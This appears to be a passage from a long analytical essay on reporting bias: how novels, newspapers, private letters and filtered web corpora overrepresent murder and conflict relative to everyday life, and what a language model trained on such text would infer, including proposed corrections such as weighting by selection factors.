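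Oh's main examples are two Japanese novels. In Eto Mori's *Colorful*, a spirit has to live in the body of a boy called Makoto and find out what mistake it made in its past life. It makes little effort to do so, and eventually learns that it has been Makoto all along. In Emi Yagi's *Diary of a Void*, a woman whose male colleagues treat her badly tells them she is pregnant and keeps up the lie for forty weeks. Neither book has a villain, and both main characters are mostly passive.

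Neither book is about an ordinary life, however. *Colorful* begins with a boy's suicide, and the heroine of *Diary of a Void* is an office worker who fakes a pregnancy. *Diary of a Void* arguably also has a conflict, between its heroine and her circumstances. The four-part pattern depends on a turn that makes readers see everything before it differently, and such turns are rare in life. Stories without an opponent therefore still favor striking events, although they may leave more room for quiet ones.

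The pattern is also a poor summary of East Asian literature. According to Oh, the researcher Ryuko Kubota objects that such generalisations rest on small selections of texts, and that Japanese scholars have no settled definition of the pattern. Some English speakers use the same pattern in essays. Western writing also has forms with little or no conflict. Writers Helping Writers, an advice site for authors, lists fan-fiction "fluff", in which characters from an existing book or film simply enjoy each other's company.

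### How people die in novels

None of this measures how much violence novels contain. In *Why people die in novels*, Morin, Acerbi and Sobchuk (2019) compared deaths in fiction with deaths in life. They searched Wikipedia for plot summaries of twentieth-century American novels and kept those that were complete and at least 200 words long. They took one novel per author and left out books for children and young adults, which Wikipedia covers heavily and which handle violent death differently. Of the final 744 novels, they classed 349 as general fiction, 156 as violent genres such as crime and war, 167 as science fiction and 72 as fantasy.

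Two of the researchers and a third person who did not know the hypothesis read the summaries, counted the characters, and recorded who died and how. They counted a character only if the summary picked out that individual, which included "the doctor's creature" but not "the ship's crew". All three coded the same 20 books as a check and agreed well.

In 489 of the 744 summaries, at least one character died. Homicide accounted for 44% of the deaths in those novels on average, compared with 8% among real Americans aged 15 to 49 in 1990, a selection factor of about 5.5. In the novels Morin and colleagues classed as general fiction, homicide's share was 27%, a factor of a little over three. Suicide had about the same share of deaths in novels as in life, and accidents had less than half their real share. Animals caused 1.7% of the deaths in novels and executions 1.2%, while each causes less than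 0.1% of real deaths.

Morin and colleagues chose adults under 50 because the main characters of novels tend to be fairly young. Older people mostly die of disease, so including them would make real homicide look much rarer and the novels look less realistic. For the same reason, the factor of 5.5 is not comparable with the 43 that Our World in Data found for the New York Times, which is based on deaths at all ages. Homicide does, however, make up roughly two-fifths of both the newspaper's coverage of causes of death and the deaths in the novels.

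To estimate how dangerous it is to be a character in a novel, which shares of deaths don't show, Morin and colleagues needed to know how much time each plot covers. Plot summaries often leave this out, so two of the researchers independently picked out novels that seemed to span a year or less. They discarded the many novels they disagreed about and kept 180, then treated each plot as lasting exactly one year. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 people, with the last column calculated from their figures.

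| Cause | Americans aged 15–49, 1990 | All 180 novels | The 82 general novels | General novels compared with life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 15 | 10,909 | 6,233 | about 420 times |
| Suicide | 16 | 2,068 | 2,439 | about 150 times |
| Accident | 34 | 2,052 | 1,782 | about 50 times |
| Natural causes | 107 | 3,131 | 4,732 | about 45 times |
| All causes | 173 | 19,000 | 16,108 | about 90 times |

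The figure of 10,909 means that roughly one character in nine is murdered within the year. Morin and colleagues say that a character's chance of being killed by another person is a hundred times the real one. This is cautious, since it holds even against the highest homicide estimate they found for any country they checked, 91 per 100,000. *The ordeal simulation hypothesis*, Acerbi's blog post about the research, says that the overall death rate in novels is three orders of magnitude above the real one, but the numbers he gives, 19,000 against 100 to 200, make it about two.

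The figure for all 180 novels overstates the danger in a typical novel. Crime, war and other violent genres make up 77 of the 180 (43%), compared with 21% of the full set, because a thriller's story is more likely than a family saga's to fit inside a year. General fiction is a fairer guide, and its murder rate of 6,233 is still about 420 times the real one.

Assuming that every plot lasts one year greatly understates the yearly rate for a plot that takes a fortnight and triples it for one that lasts three years. Morin and colleagues say their conclusions would hold even if they had underestimated the length of every plot by a factor of two or three.

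The use of summaries is a bigger problem. Summary writers keep the characters who matter to the plot, and murder victims often do. Suppose a novel has 60 named characters, two of whom are murdered, and the summary mentions both victims and six other characters. The murder rate is 3% in the book and 25% in the summary. The research therefore measured the risk to characters important enough to mention, not to everyone in the book.

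Even so, this can't account for the whole gap. If every summary kept all the murders but only a tenth of the cast, and every plot lasted three years, the rate in general fiction would fall to about 210 per 100,000. That is still 14 times the American rate and more than twice the highest national estimate. The evidence that novels exaggerate murder is strong, although the figure of 10,909 is only a rough estimate.

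These figures cover American novels that had good Wikipedia summaries in 2014, which are probably the better-known ones. Each novel counts equally, however many people read it. The summaries of the other 255 novels, about a third of the total, mention no death.

### Letters and diaries

If novelists put in murders to make their stories gripping, private letters and diaries should mention violent death less often than novels do. Morin and colleagues registered this prediction before running their analysis. They compared 811 novels by women, from 1751 to 1953, with 10,810 private documents (6,095 letters and 4,715 diary entries) written by 156 American women between 1675 and 1953. They didn't use newspapers for the comparison because journalists may use the same storytelling techniques as novelists. For the same reason, they left out memoirs and women who had published in their lifetimes. The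 novels included 188 children's books that the team had meant to exclude but noticed too late.

The researchers split a standard list of words about death into words that clearly imply killing (such as "killer", "execution" and "war"), words for death in general, and words for accidents. A program then counted these words. The researchers expected novels to have more killing words and about the same number of general ones.

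The prediction failed. Novels and the private documents did not detectably differ in how often they used killing words. After allowing for differences between individual authors, novels had about four fewer per million words, with a standard error of nine. Words for death in general were far more common than killing words in both kinds of text. Novels for adults had more death words than letters, but no more than diaries. The test for accidents was close to useless, because forms of "drown" were the only words on the list that appeared.

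People can use such words without meaning anything violent, so Sobchuk checked every passage in the letters and diaries that contained a killing word. In more than three-quarters of cases, the writer meant a real killing, execution or war, and was not repeating something from a newspaper or a novel.

The result weakens the idea that private writing is free of the tilt towards drama. Letter writers also select what to report, and someone with one sheet of paper to cover a month will mention the neighbour's death before the laundry, for the reasons that Grice and Labov gave. On this evidence, collecting more letters and diaries would not produce a corpus with a smaller share of vocabulary about violent death.

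Acerbi goes further and writes that killing seems to be overrepresented in private writing too. The data do not quite support this, because nobody compared the letters with the deaths that happened around the women who wrote them. Many of these women lived through wars and in times when people died young. The word "war" in a letter to a husband in the army may accurately describe where he is. The documents also come from a collection, and families may have been more likely to keep wartime letters than letters about everyday life.

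Morin and colleagues found that murder is extremely common in the plots of one set of novels, and that words for killing are not unusually common in the text of another. These results are compatible, because word counts don't measure how often events happen. A novel can spend 300 pages on one murder and use the word "murder" thirty times, while a diarist can record four deaths in four lines. The plot summaries also covered novels by both men and women from the whole twentieth century, including thrillers, spy novels and war novels. The word counts covered only novels by women, up to 1953, which may include many more domestic stories.

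### Why so many murders

Morin and colleagues were testing the theory that people enjoy stories partly because stories let them rehearse "ordeals", meaning rare, severe threats that a person can react to. Acerbi compares fiction to a flight simulator, in which pilots practise emergencies without crashing. Some dangers, such as infection, are best prevented because they are hard to fight off once they have started, while others, such as an attack, call for a good reaction when they arrive. Most people learn to cope with angry dogs from real dogs, but they can't learn to survive a murder attempt by trial and error.

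This explains why homicide stands out among the causes of death in novels, and why animals kill so many characters in a country where they kill almost no real people. However, the hypothesis did not predict that natural deaths would also be far more common in novels than in life. The theory is also meant to explain fiction in particular, so the word counts should have distinguished novels from letters, but they didn't.

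Morin and colleagues criticize a rival theory that fiction trains people to understand other minds. They argue that learners need feedback, and readers of a novel can't try something and see whether it works. The same objection applies to the idea that fiction prepares people for ordeals. Reading fifty thrillers shows someone how characters react to an attacker but gives them no practice in reacting.

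The psychologist Daniel Nettle has a different explanation, which he calls supernormal conversation. As Morin and colleagues summarise it, people enjoy gossip about murders and important marriages because such events change who is dangerous and who is allied with whom. Invented events don't change readers' own social world, so novelists have to compensate by raising the stakes. This is a plausible account of why fiction is so extreme, but it too suggests that novels should contain more killing than ordinary writing, so the word counts are evidence against it.

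A third possibility is that people like information about bad things and about other people wherever they find it, and murder involves both. This would explain, without a special theory of fiction, why novels and letters have similar amounts of killing vocabulary. Acerbi now leans this way and suspects that looking for a theory of fiction alone may be misguided. He suggests that fiction may differ from other writing mainly in being freer to use content that people already find attractive.

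The usual explanations for people's taste for bad news depend on belief. People do well to take warnings seriously, because ignoring a real danger is worse than running from a false one. These explanations don't easily account for fiction, since readers don't believe the dangers in a novel are real. Morin and colleagues also point out that readers enjoy things in fiction that would repel them if they could really happen. They conclude that no single theory explains why death is so common in both kinds of writing.

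The remedy for a model trained on this text depends on which explanation is right. If only fiction overrepresents conflict, developers could train on less of it. If people favour deaths and feuds in everything they write, leaving out novels would help less. The word counts support the second explanation, but they cover only one country, one sex and one list of words.

### Courtship and the shape of plots

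Morin and colleagues extend the idea of an ordeal to events with good outcomes. Their example is choosing a husband or wife in a society that enforces lifelong monogamy, where one decision has enormous consequences and few people get much practice. By this reasoning, we would expect novels to overrepresent courtship too. They say that sex, like murder, is more central to fiction than to life, while finding food and being pregnant are not. But they counted only deaths, so they have no figure for romance to compare with the one for homicide.

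Such a figure would be harder to interpret. Murder is rare, but most twentieth-century Americans married, so a novel in which the heroine finds a husband is realistic about whether people marry. It distorts how they spend their time. An eight-month courtship can fill 400 pages, while the next forty years of marriage may get a paragraph, even though most of the quiet benefits of companionship come in those years. To measure this distortion, a researcher would need to count pages or fictional days rather than weddings.

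In *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes* (2016), Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues tried to measure the shape of whole plots. They scored the words in 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, for how happy or unhappy they are, then plotted the average score in a window moving through each book. Most of the curves resembled one of six patterns, including a steady rise, a steady fall, and a fall followed by a rise. The curves show that fortunes in stories go up and down in recognisable ways, but they do not measure conflict, because a funeral and a quarrel can use equally unhappy words. Without matching curves for real lives, they also cannot show how much more fortunes vary in books.

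Boyd, Blackburn and Pennebaker (2020) came closer to measuring tension in *The narrative arc*, which analysed about 40,000 novels, film scripts and other stories. Words that set the scene, such as articles and prepositions, were most common at the beginning. Words for working things out, such as "think" and "because", became more frequent as the characters got into difficulties and less frequent once they got out of them. Newspaper science reports, talks and court opinions had different patterns. Stories that followed the usual pattern closely were no more popular than others, which is some evidence against the idea that readers demand it. But the study compared only published or filmed stories, so it can't show how stories with no tension would have fared.

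Acerbi writes that English-language fiction has become steadily more negative over the past two centuries, and song lyrics over the past fifty years. If that is right, a collection of out-of-copyright fiction would be somewhat less negative than a collection of recent fiction.

### The ordinary days in between

A count of murders in plot summaries leaves out most of what is in a novel. In *The Bourgeois* (2013), the literary scholar Franco Moretti counted three turning points in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*: Elizabeth and Darcy meet and dislike each other, he proposes and she refuses, and she finally accepts. In between, he counted about 110 episodes in which the two meet, talk, or hear and think about each other without changing the direction of the story. He called these fillers. They were rare in novels around 1800 and common a century later, and he thought readers enjoyed them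 because they offered a kind of regularity that suited middle-class life.

On this view, the nineteenth-century novel is one of the best records of everyday life. Novelists described thousands of ordinary days that no government statistician recorded, such as a family's wet Thursday in a small English town. In *Mimesis* (1946), the German scholar Erich Auerbach argued that ancient writers mostly kept everyday life for comedy and serious treatment for people of high rank, and that the daily lives of ordinary people became a fully serious subject only in the modern realist novel. A learner should therefore get less information about such lives from older literature than from novels written since about 1830.

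In *The Reality Effect* (1968), the French critic Roland Barthes discussed a barometer that hangs above a piano in Gustave Flaubert's story *A Simple Heart* but plays no part in the plot. He argued that such objects are there to make the reader feel that the story is real. If so, their number reflects literary fashion as much as household contents. A reader could learn from French fiction that barometers hung on walls, but not how many French homes had one.

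Everyday scenes can also be unhappy. One of Auerbach's best-known passages is about a dinner in Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* where nothing in particular happens. Emma sits opposite her husband in a small, damp room with a smoking stove, and all the bitterness of her life seems to her to be on the plate. Novelists are very good at portraying this kind of quiet harm. A couple who enjoy their dinner night after night give a novelist less material, unless the reader already knows that one of them will leave or die.

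The weight the fillers deserve depends on what a corpus contains. A model trained on the full text of *Pride and Prejudice* gets the walks, the card games and the hundred or so conversations along with the proposals, while one trained on a Wikipedia summary gets the proposals and Lydia's elopement but almost nothing of the Bennets' evenings at home.

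## How much news and fiction training text contains, and what surrounds it

Language models learn mostly from web pages, and most web pages are neither news nor fiction. The main source is Common Crawl, a foundation that has copied the web for nearly two decades and gives the copies away. The pages aren't labeled by type, so developers have trained models on trillions of words with little idea how much was crime reporting and how much came from shopping sites.

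*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a sample of web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. After cleaning, the sample held 200 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Language models labelled a million web pages, and the team trained a much smaller program to imitate those labels and sort the whole sample. The largest language model was fairly sure of a page's format about four times in five, and in those cases the small program agreed with it 92% of the time.

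The table gives ten of the 24 formats. The last two columns show the shares in the roughly 15% of the text that each of two leading quality filters scored highest.

| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
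| Nonfiction writing (essays, profiles, obituaries) | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge article (such as Wikipedia) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Tutorial (including recipes) | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

News articles and creative writing together make up about a ninth of the cleaned text. Creative writing covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. Fan fiction isn't listed separately, and most of what the crawl picked up is presumably included in the 1.9% classed as creative writing. Other categories also contain some drama, since people argue about murder trials in comment sections and retell films on their blogs.

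Crime and law make up 3.1% of the text by topic, nearly as much as food and dining at 3.6%. Most people eat several times a day but go years without dealing with the police, so even this mixed corpus heavily overrepresents crime relative to everyday life.

### From libraries to web crawls

Earlier developers built corpora more selectively, from Wikipedia, Reddit and collections of books such as BookCorpus, but they did not always know what these sources contained. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), an audit of BookCorpus written years after researchers began training on it, warns that popular datasets can have "worrisome attributes when sparsely documented".

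Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens released in 2024, still had separate sources for news and books. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, sampled it after excluding code, mathematics and scientific papers. They aimed for a sample with 21% from a crawl of news sites, 5% from the old books of Project Gutenberg and 5% from Reddit, shares they say match Dolma's own.

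*Olmo 3* (2025) breaks down the six trillion tokens used to train an openly documented model: 76.1% general web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% computer code, 2.6% web pages about mathematics, and 0.04% Wikipedia and its sister site for textbooks. It gives no separate figures for news, novels or forum threads, and any that were included came in with the web pages. If Wettig and colleagues' shares held for those pages, news would make up between 3% and 7% of the whole mix and creative writing between 1% and 4%, depending on the filter. These are rough guesses, because Olmo's developers also changed the balance of topics.

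Developers who use little news have plenty available. *Infini-News* (2026) extracted the text of 1.357 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a small model for classifying and searching text. Its developers took just 0.8% of their first-stage tokens from that archive, which they valued for its up-to-date prose full of names. Another 79% came from web pages that had passed the FineWeb-Edu filter. If 6.7% of those pages were news, as in the table, they supplied over six times as much news as the archive.

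The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the makeup of their training data. Even companies that let anyone download their models rarely disclose what is in the training data, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), and disclosure is becoming rarer as the datasets grow. A closed model may have been trained on far more or far fewer novels and newspaper archives than the open ones.

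### One story on three hundred sites

Suppose a news agency sends out a report of a plane crash and 300 newspapers put it on their websites. A raw crawl would contain the report 300 times, and a model trained on it would have to predict the same sentences 300 times.

Olmo's developers started with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules against spam, very short pages and languages other than English cut these to about 38.8 billion, and the developers then removed copies in three stages. First they deleted exact copies, which removed two-thirds of the remaining documents. Next they looked for near-copies, such as pages from different sites that differ only in their headers and footers, and kept the most recently crawled page from each group. Finally they cut long passages that recurred across the remaining text, keeping at least one instance of each. This left 9.7 billion documents, probably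 with only one copy of the crash report.

Other developers give extra weight to pages that the crawl found many times, on the theory that people copy what is good. In *K2-V2* (2025), a page with between 101 and 1,000 copies counts eight times. The crash report could therefore count 300 times, eight times or once, depending on who prepared the corpus. The effect on the K2-V2 mix is small, because pages in that range make up only about 0.3% of it.

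Deduplication removes copies of an article but keeps separately written articles about the same event. If 40 of the 300 newspapers sent their own reporters, their 40 articles would be worded differently and would all remain, along with the follow-ups on the inquiry, the funerals and the lawsuits. Deduplication would therefore correct only part of homicide's large share of the coverage.

Cruder filtering rules can also shift the balance between genres. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes C4, a corpus made from one month of Common Crawl in 2019. Its developers deleted every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, and every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. A newspaper report passes through these filters almost unchanged. A chapter of a novel is deleted if it contains one listed word, and a recipe probably loses its list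 of ingredients, since those lines rarely end in punctuation.

### What counts as quality

After cleaning, developers usually score pages for quality and keep the best. The FineWeb-Edu classifier rates how educational a page is, imitating the ratings of a larger language model. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both reduce the share of news, FineWeb-Edu by a quarter and DCLM by more than half.

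The FineWeb-Edu filter cuts creative writing by about a third, while the DCLM filter nearly triples it, leaving more fiction than news. DCLM probably keeps more fiction because it looks for text like chatbot conversations, and people often ask chatbots for stories. *Common Corpus* (2025) cites research in which more than 30% of users' requests were for creative writing such as stories, role-play and poems, and notes that such writing is scarce in training data.

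The filters also reduce the share of text about domestic life. Food and dining fell from 3.6% of the text to 1.4% under FineWeb-Edu and 2.2% under DCLM. Home and hobbies, which includes gardening and pets, fell from 5.9% to 3.0% and 2.4%, respectively. Crime and law went from 3.1% to 2.2% under FineWeb-Edu and 3.3% under DCLM. Crime had a slightly smaller share than food before filtering, but about one and a half times food's share after either filter. This shift was unintended, and a page about how a court works probably scores higher for education than a page about someone's Sunday lunch.

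Developers can also reduce the share of news and fiction. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different blends of the 24 formats, then estimated which blend would do best on a test of exam questions and a test of everyday common sense. That blend had 3.1% news, 0.3% creative writing and 20.3% tutorials. When they repeated the exercise for topics, home and hobbies rose to 10.9%. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), a model trained on news alone scored far below one trained on a broader class of narrative text. Developers who choose their data by such tests have a reason to cut news and fiction even if they don't care about drama, and page classifiers let them do it. *FlexOlmo* (2025) used one to separate news and creative writing from the rest of a web corpus.

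### Conflict by the passage

A page's format does not show how much conflict it contains, since a report on a flower show is also a news article. Johnson and colleagues measured how central conflict was to three-sentence passages on a scale from 1 to 5, counting quarrels between people, struggles within one person, and opposition from institutions or the physical world. People rated 400 passages and a language model rated 25,000. A smaller program trained on the model's ratings then scored about 13 million. On conflict, the program agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other.

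Reddit and Project Gutenberg scored high for conflict, as did pages about crime and law, while Wikipedia scored low. Across the whole sample, though, the typical score was close to 1, the bottom of the scale. Ordinary web text would presumably score lower still, because the researchers had chosen three-quarters of the passages using another program that rated them as likely to be narrative. However, Johnson and colleagues warn that their absolute figures do not carry over to Dolma as a whole. The passages were also only three sentences long, so one from the middle of a murder mystery may contain no conflict.

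Text that reports no events, such as a page selling kettles, does not reduce the overrepresentation of conflict, because selection factors depend only on the events that a text reports. Adding a billion such pages to a corpus would make murder a smaller share of the words, but the number of murders reported for every peaceful breakfast would stay the same. Only adding text about peaceful breakfasts would lower that ratio.

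### Positive words and bad events

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected about five million ratings of 100,000 words from 24 corpora, including news and books, in ten languages. On average, the words in every corpus were rated positive, which seems to contradict the idea that writing dwells on the bad.

For *Positivity of the English language* (2011), researchers chose words only by how often people use them, so that they could not favour cheerful or gloomy ones. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate how happy each word made them feel, from 1 (least happy) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most happy), and averaged 50 ratings per word. Dodds and colleagues also found that words kept much the same score in translation, and that the tilt towards positive words did not depend on how common a word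 was, so a handful of very frequent pleasant words cannot explain it.

The method can make language look slightly positive when it isn't, if raters tend to give neutral words such as "table" a 5.5 instead of a 5. The result also depends on the task, because experiments that asked people to come up with emotional words found a strong negative bias. Dodds and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of single words had conflicting results, but they say that adjusting for how often people use each word tends to restore the positive result.

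The most serious limitation for studying events is that raters saw each word alone. Nearly every word in "The smiling bride, her parents and all the laughing children were aboard the sunlit ferry that never reached the island" is pleasant or neutral, but the sentence describes a catastrophe. "The surgeon found no cancer, no infection and no bleeding" contains several very negative words but is very good news for the patient.

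Even a plainly worded report of a killing can score as positive. Suppose a 400-word article contains five words such as "murdered" and "stabbed", each rated 1.5, and its other 395 words average 5.5. The article scores 5.45, which is above neutral, because most of its words are ones like "street", "family", "morning" and "said". A newspaper that printed only such articles would still have a positive average.

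Word ratings therefore describe the vocabulary people use, while selection factors describe which events they use it for. The positive average rating is good evidence against the claim that language itself is gloomy, but almost no evidence about whether murders are overrepresented. The count of negative news posts on Facebook is more relevant because it is based on classifying whole posts.

### Where people write about quiet lives

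If only text about everyday life can offset text about murders, personal blogs are the obvious place to look for it. They make up 22.9% of the cleaned web text, more than twice the share of news and fiction combined. But the category includes anyone's experiences and opinions, such as complaints about phones and politicians, and bloggers choose what is worth posting. The letters and diaries of American women used words for killing about as often as novels did, so private or amateur writing is not necessarily calm.

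Recipes and gardening guides are about quiet goods, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of freely licensed and public-domain text, deliberately includes Foodista, a recipe site maintained by its users. But instructions rarely have a person in them. In Johnson and colleagues' ratings, tutorials scored high for concrete detail and low for most other things, including characters' feelings and thoughts. A recipe gives the ingredients and steps and ends before anyone eats. The long introductions on recipe sites, about a grandmother's kitchen or a wet weekend with the children, may be a better record of contentment than the recipes.

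Forum posts do involve people, usually people with a problem. Gardeners rarely start a thread to say that their beans are healthy. Reddit's high score for conflict fits this pattern. One of the Reddit passages that Johnson and colleagues print is by someone who has decided to forgive a violent parent. They contrast it with a passage from the opposite end of the same statistical scale, in which the writer walks to the post office while the wind strips the ash trees. Still, a post about a problem often implies that there were earlier years without it. Someone who asks why her roses have black spots "this summer" implies that they were healthy last summer.

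A parish newsletter records things that a newspaper would leave out, such as the harvest supper and the names of those who washed up afterwards. Wettig and colleagues' scheme would probably class it as an announcement from an organisation, a category that also includes corporate press releases and makes up 3.4% of the text. DCLM's filter cuts that share to 0.6%. Newsletters are also biased, because their writers want people to come to the next event and are unlikely to mention that the last one was dull.

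User reviews may be the most direct record of satisfaction with ordinary things. Websites ask customers for reviews whether or not anything went wrong, so people who would not otherwise write about a quiet hotel room or a comfortable pair of shoes will say they liked them. Reviews make up 1.9% of the cleaned web text, the same share as creative writing, and 0.2% after the FineWeb-Edu filter.

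## What a learner can infer from text that selects for drama

Someone who knows how strongly writers select each kind of event can calculate how wrong a learner will be if it assumes that events happen as often as they appear in text. Reversing the calculation corrects the error, but only for events that somebody has counted independently.

### The selection formula

Let p(e) be the share of real events that are of kind e, s(e) the selection factor for that kind, and q(e) its share of the events in text. Then

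q(e) = p(e)s(e) / Σ p(e′)s(e′)

Σ means a sum over all kinds of event e′. Dividing by this sum makes the shares in text add up to 100%. The sum is already 1 for selection factors as defined earlier, so the division matters only when s is in other units, such as articles per death.

The table applies the formula to four of the fifteen causes of death that Our World in Data compared with the New York Times's coverage in 2023. The factors for cancer and accidents, and the weights in the last column, are calculated from Our World in Data's shares.

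| Cause | Share of deaths, p | Share of coverage, q | Selection factor, s | Weight, 1/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.097 | 10.4 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.24 | 0.80 |
| Homicide | just under 1% | about 40% | 43 | 0.023 |

Dividing one q by another cancels the sum and leaves the real odds of the two kinds of event multiplied by the ratio of their selection factors. For homicide against heart disease, that ratio is 43 divided by 0.097, or about 445. About 31 Americans died of heart disease for each one who was killed, but the newspaper ran about 14 articles on homicide for each one on heart disease. It covered accidents almost in proportion to the deaths they caused, so a reader's estimate of their share of deaths from the newspaper alone would be only slightly too high.

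Suppose a learner reads the articles one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every cause of death. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting such a learner, picks the probabilities m(e) that make the whole run of articles most probable. For N articles, the logarithm of that joint probability is N Σ q(e) log m(e). This falls short of its maximum by N Σ q(e) log(q(e)/m(e)), which is zero if m equals q and positive otherwise. With enough text, the learner therefore settles on q, whatever p is. Pretraining fits a language model in the same way, with words in place of causes of death.

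Training on the newspaper's articles would push even a learner that started with correct beliefs about causes of death towards the newspaper's proportions. About 93% of the articles on homicide or heart disease concern homicide, which causes 3% of the deaths from the two. A learner that knew the 3% figure and expected coverage to match it would give each article, on a geometric average, about a twentieth of the probability given by a learner that expected 93%.

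Reading more newspapers with the same reporting habits would only make the learner surer of the wrong number, and studying the counts more closely would not reveal the right one. A hundred reports of burglaries could mean a hundred burglaries, all reported, or a thousand, of which one in ten was reported. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes this problem for counts of incidents in health care and public safety, where the reported number alone is not enough to separate the true number from the rate of reporting.

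### Weighting by 1/s

Counting each article 1/s times corrects for this selection. Out of 1,000 New York Times articles on the fifteen causes of death, the 28 on heart disease would then count as about 290 and the roughly 400 on homicide as about nine, which matches the proportions in the death records. Developers can use such weights in training, much as K2-V2's developers gave extra weight to pages that the web crawl had found many times.

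The weights require an independent count, though, and here that count came from the death records, which already contain the answer. Weighting the articles by cause is therefore useful only for learning something else from them, such as how old people are when they die or how long they are ill first. Gordon and Van Durme noted that a full model of reporting bias would need real-world frequencies for every kind of event of interest. Governments count deaths, crashes and marriages, but no one counts family quarrels or pleasant walks.

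Weighting also doesn't correct for selection within a category. An article on Damar Hamlin's cardiac arrest would count about ten times, like every other article on heart disease. A learner could get the share of deaths from heart disease right and still think the typical patient is a young athlete. Finer weights, by age and sex, would help here, but they need more detailed counts, and a reported case may be unusual in some way that nobody recorded.

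If s is zero, the repair fails completely, because no weight can restore an event that nobody wrote about. A value close to zero is nearly as bad. If three bloggers in the corpus described an uneventful Tuesday evening, the weights would make those three evenings represent everyone's, including incidental details such as what the bloggers ate.

Image captions are a well-studied case of text with very low selection factors. People rarely mention how many objects are in a photograph, which one is on the left, or what is missing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web collection of some two billion captioned images, describe where things are in relation to each other. They tested models of different sizes trained on image-caption pairs, with up to 25 times as much data. On left, right, on and under,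 the models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. On negation they scored worse than guessing, since they tended to ignore the word "not".

Asking people for the missing information worked better than collecting more captions. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 images under different instructions. Under the usual instructions, 2 captions in 100 contained a real negation and 2 mentioned what came before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for both, those counts rose to 52 and 44. Asking for one kind of information did not bring out the others, and longer captions mostly added more of what people already mentioned. Fine-tuning a model on data with about as much counting as the researchers' instructions produced raised its counting score from about 50 to 54, while people scored 100. Several commercial models scored much higher, so the gap can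 be narrowed, but outsiders can't tell how because the training data are secret.

These captions have nothing to do with drama, but a comparable step for quiet lives would be to ask people to record their ordinary days, as statistical offices do in time-use surveys, rather than wait for them to post about one.

### Estimating frequency from surprise

Before large language models, some researchers tried to use text to estimate how often events normally happen without counting mentions of those events. *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (Gordon and Schubert, 2012) relied on sentences that imply a normal rate, such as "Bob hasn't slept in two days". Few people would bother to write that Bob hasn't slept in two hours. The method depends on people's habit of reporting the unusual, which also makes event counts misleading.

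They took their everyday actions, such as eating bread or greeting a friend, from the claims that Knext had extracted. They kept those that looked like events rather than continuing states, and then those that people described as regular, with phrases such as "like clockwork" or "every week". For each one, a program searched newswire, Wikipedia, blogs, old books and several standard collections of English for three kinds of phrase:

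- **Explicit frequencies**, such as "his daily bread" or "our weekly meeting".
- **Defied expectations**, such as "hadn't slept in days", which suggest that the action normally happens at least that often.
- **Last reports**, such as "walked the dog yesterday", which suggest that it happens at most about that often. Nobody who showers every day says "I took a shower last year".

The program sorted the matches into five categories, from hourly to yearly, and chose one category for each kind of phrase. For the first two kinds, it started at hourly and moved to the next category as long as that had at least two-thirds as many matches as the current one. For example, if it had found 5 complaints about not sleeping for hours, 60 about days and 20 about weeks, it would have moved from hours to days and stopped there, ignoring the people who claimed not to have slept in weeks. For last reports,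 it worked in the opposite direction, from yearly to hourly.

This left up to three answers, and the program kept the two with the most matches. If they were far apart, it chose the more frequent one, assuming the other came from exaggeration. If they were close, it chose the less frequent one. For example, people say they haven't showered for hours or for days, and the program chose days.

Two judges, apparently Gordon and Schubert themselves, rated whether 200 of the results were reasonable, on a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). A typical item said that a person who drives taxis regularly is apt to do so daily or several times a week. The average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46, about halfway between leaning towards agreement and being unsure. Labelling everything "daily", the most common category, scored 3.06 and 3.51. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the judges rated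 the "daily" labels on a sample that still included irregular actions, though Gordon and Schubert considered this fair because picking out the regular actions was part of the job. The program was not very good at that part, as the judges thought about 30 of 100 actions it had rejected as irregular could be regular.

The result is better than a guess, but the method covers only habits. Gordon and Schubert left out large, rare events such as earthquakes, and their test for regularity excludes things like overcoming adversity, which depend on circumstances. The method therefore can't estimate a murder rate. Its estimates also apply only to people who have the habit, so it could show that taxi drivers drive most days but not how many people drive taxis. Even phrases that state a frequency can mislead. One of their examples, from a British corpus, says that clashes between students and security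 forces happened almost daily, which was reported because it was so unusual.

Other researchers modelled why writers leave facts out. A news story may say that someone is a Canadian citizen without saying where she was born, because readers will assume it was Canada. If she had been born in Egypt, the story would probably mention it. A missing birthplace is thus weak evidence for Canada. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, by a group at Oregon State University, used this idea to learn general rules from news and web text, treating a fact as more likely to be missing if a reader could infer it. In effect, this makes s depend on what readers can infer, so a low count need not mean a low frequency.

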